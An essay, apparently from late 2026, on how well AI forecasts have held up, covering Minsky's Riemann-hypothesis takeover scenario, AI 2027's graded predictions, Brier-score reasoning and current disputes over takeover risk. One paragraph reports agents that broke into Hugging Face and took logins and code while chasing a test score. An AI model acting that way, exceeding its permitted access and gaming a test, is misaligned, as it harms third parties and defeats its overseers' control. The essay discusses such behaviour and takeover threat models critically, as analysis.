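Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with suggesting that an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The goal is harmless, but it gives the program no reason to leave resources for anyone else.

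The proof now exists, and the catastrophe Minsky imagined did not happen. He was wrong about the means, at least for this problem, because he assumed that even a very capable machine would need far more hardware than people would willingly give it. The researchers who expected the proof to take until 2054 also overestimated the difficulty, though their forecast did not involve dismantling the planet.

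The event is much weaker evidence about the scenario's point that a harmless goal can give a system a reason to take what it hasn't been given. A mathematician guided Claude's approach, though Alpöge says Claude was far ahead by the end. Claude also reached its goal with the computers it had and didn't need to seize others, so its restraint tells us little about what it would do if it got stuck.

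A better test would give a system a harmless goal and block the permitted way of reaching it. OpenAI accidentally ran something like this in July, when agents trying to score well on a test broke into Hugging Face and took logins and code. Minsky's scenario, in which a system takes over the Earth's resources, would require much more ability than these agents had, but their harmless goal does not excuse the break-in.

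The proof also weakens the inference people sometimes draw from such stories that an AI capable of one astonishing feat could perform all the others. A real system has now solved the Riemann hypothesis, as Sable could in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, but that doesn't mean it could carry out the rest of Sable's plan.

### Feats that came late

In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Seven years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the chess champion in 1997. Both feats were feasible, but the forecasts were decades too early.

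Driverless cars have a similar history. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, but Tesla's service began in 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported, but it had paused driverless trips on freeways.

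AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, five of which have been resolved. Four were too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The fifth, which forecast an Olympiad gold medal, was correct. The site picks the most widely publicized predictions, which may well be less accurate than the rest. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, rates 33 of 69 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

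The best-documented recent case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one of the two endings, kills nearly everyone by about 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's many dated numbers with what happened.

They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than in the scenario, and AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

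The pace can be turned into new dates. The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, occupies 2027, which began about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65 percent of the pace,

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the pace to about 75 percent, which would bring those dates forward to August 2027 and December 2028. Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90 percent.

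This calculation assumes that the rest of the story unfolds at the same speed as the beginning, and the authors' forecasts differed from its result. By the start of 2026, they had moved fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

The grading also covers only the part of the scenario that is easier to check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can score the scenario's claims about whether the AI is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. Revenue and benchmark scores could match the scenario exactly even if the AI turned out to be trustworthy, and could differ from it even if the AI did not.

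Another comment there quotes Alexander's review of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30 percent a year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 (1.3⁵) and the real rate by 243 (3⁵), so one wrong assumption can badly skew a careful model with many parts.

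Many of the feats that came earlier than forecast took place entirely inside computers, while many that came later needed equipment, roads or customers. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament likewise underestimated AI and overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 for nanotechnology was also too early.

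This pattern is a reason to be more suspicious of an expert's "not for decades" when the feat is proving a theorem or breaking into a computer system than when it is building a factory. The pattern has exceptions, though. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected.

### What one resolved forecast is worth

Suppose that in 2025 two people forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. One gave it 10 percent and the other 40 percent. The Brier score for a forecast *f* is

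(*f* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. (The scores from Tetlock's tournament are on a scale twice as large.)

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 40% | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 |

The event happened, so the person who gave it a 40 percent chance did much better than the person who gave it 10 percent. But one event isn't enough to show who had the better judgement. If the true chance was 20 percent, the 10 percent forecast would score 0.17 on average and the 40 percent forecast 0.20, where lower is better, so the better forecaster would lose one time in five. The outcome favours the 40 percent forecaster by 4 to 1, which is about as strong as the evidence from two heads in a row that a coin is double-headed rather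 than fair.

More questions help in comparing forecasters only if the questions are fairly independent. On the Olympiad and the three benchmarks, the tournament's experts assigned the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than one would. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Across the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

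Brier scores, where lower is better, also barely penalise people who call everything impossible. If 100 feats each have a 2 percent chance of happening, someone who gives every one of them zero will score 0.0200 on average, while someone who correctly gives 2 percent will score 0.0196. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A sceptic can therefore build an excellent record without being able to tell which unlikely feat will happen.

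None of the resolved questions was about superintelligence, and the questions on extinction may never produce a useful score. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38 percent over the experts' 3 percent by only

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03 to 1

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term views. The resolved questions about AI mostly concern benchmarks and similar measures of progress. A forecaster could get all of them right and still know very little about whether a superintelligence would seek power, or whether people could stop it.

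### The disagreement in late 2026

The recent surprises have led some people to shorten their forecasts considerably. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November), he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

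Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. By then the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, so the two weren't disagreeing about whether AI could prove it.

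Much depends on how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. A computer can check a Lean proof as soon as it is written, but testing an idea for training an AI requires expensive experiments. In an October test of this second kind of work by the research group Epoch AI, the better of two models achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human method. Patel may still be right, because models went from poor to very good at research mathematics in a short time.

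People who study the dangers are no closer to agreement. Christiano did not mean his SmartVault counterexamples as forecasts, but he has since made one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. That is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' median from 2022, and no question that has resolved since then shows which estimate is closer to the truth.
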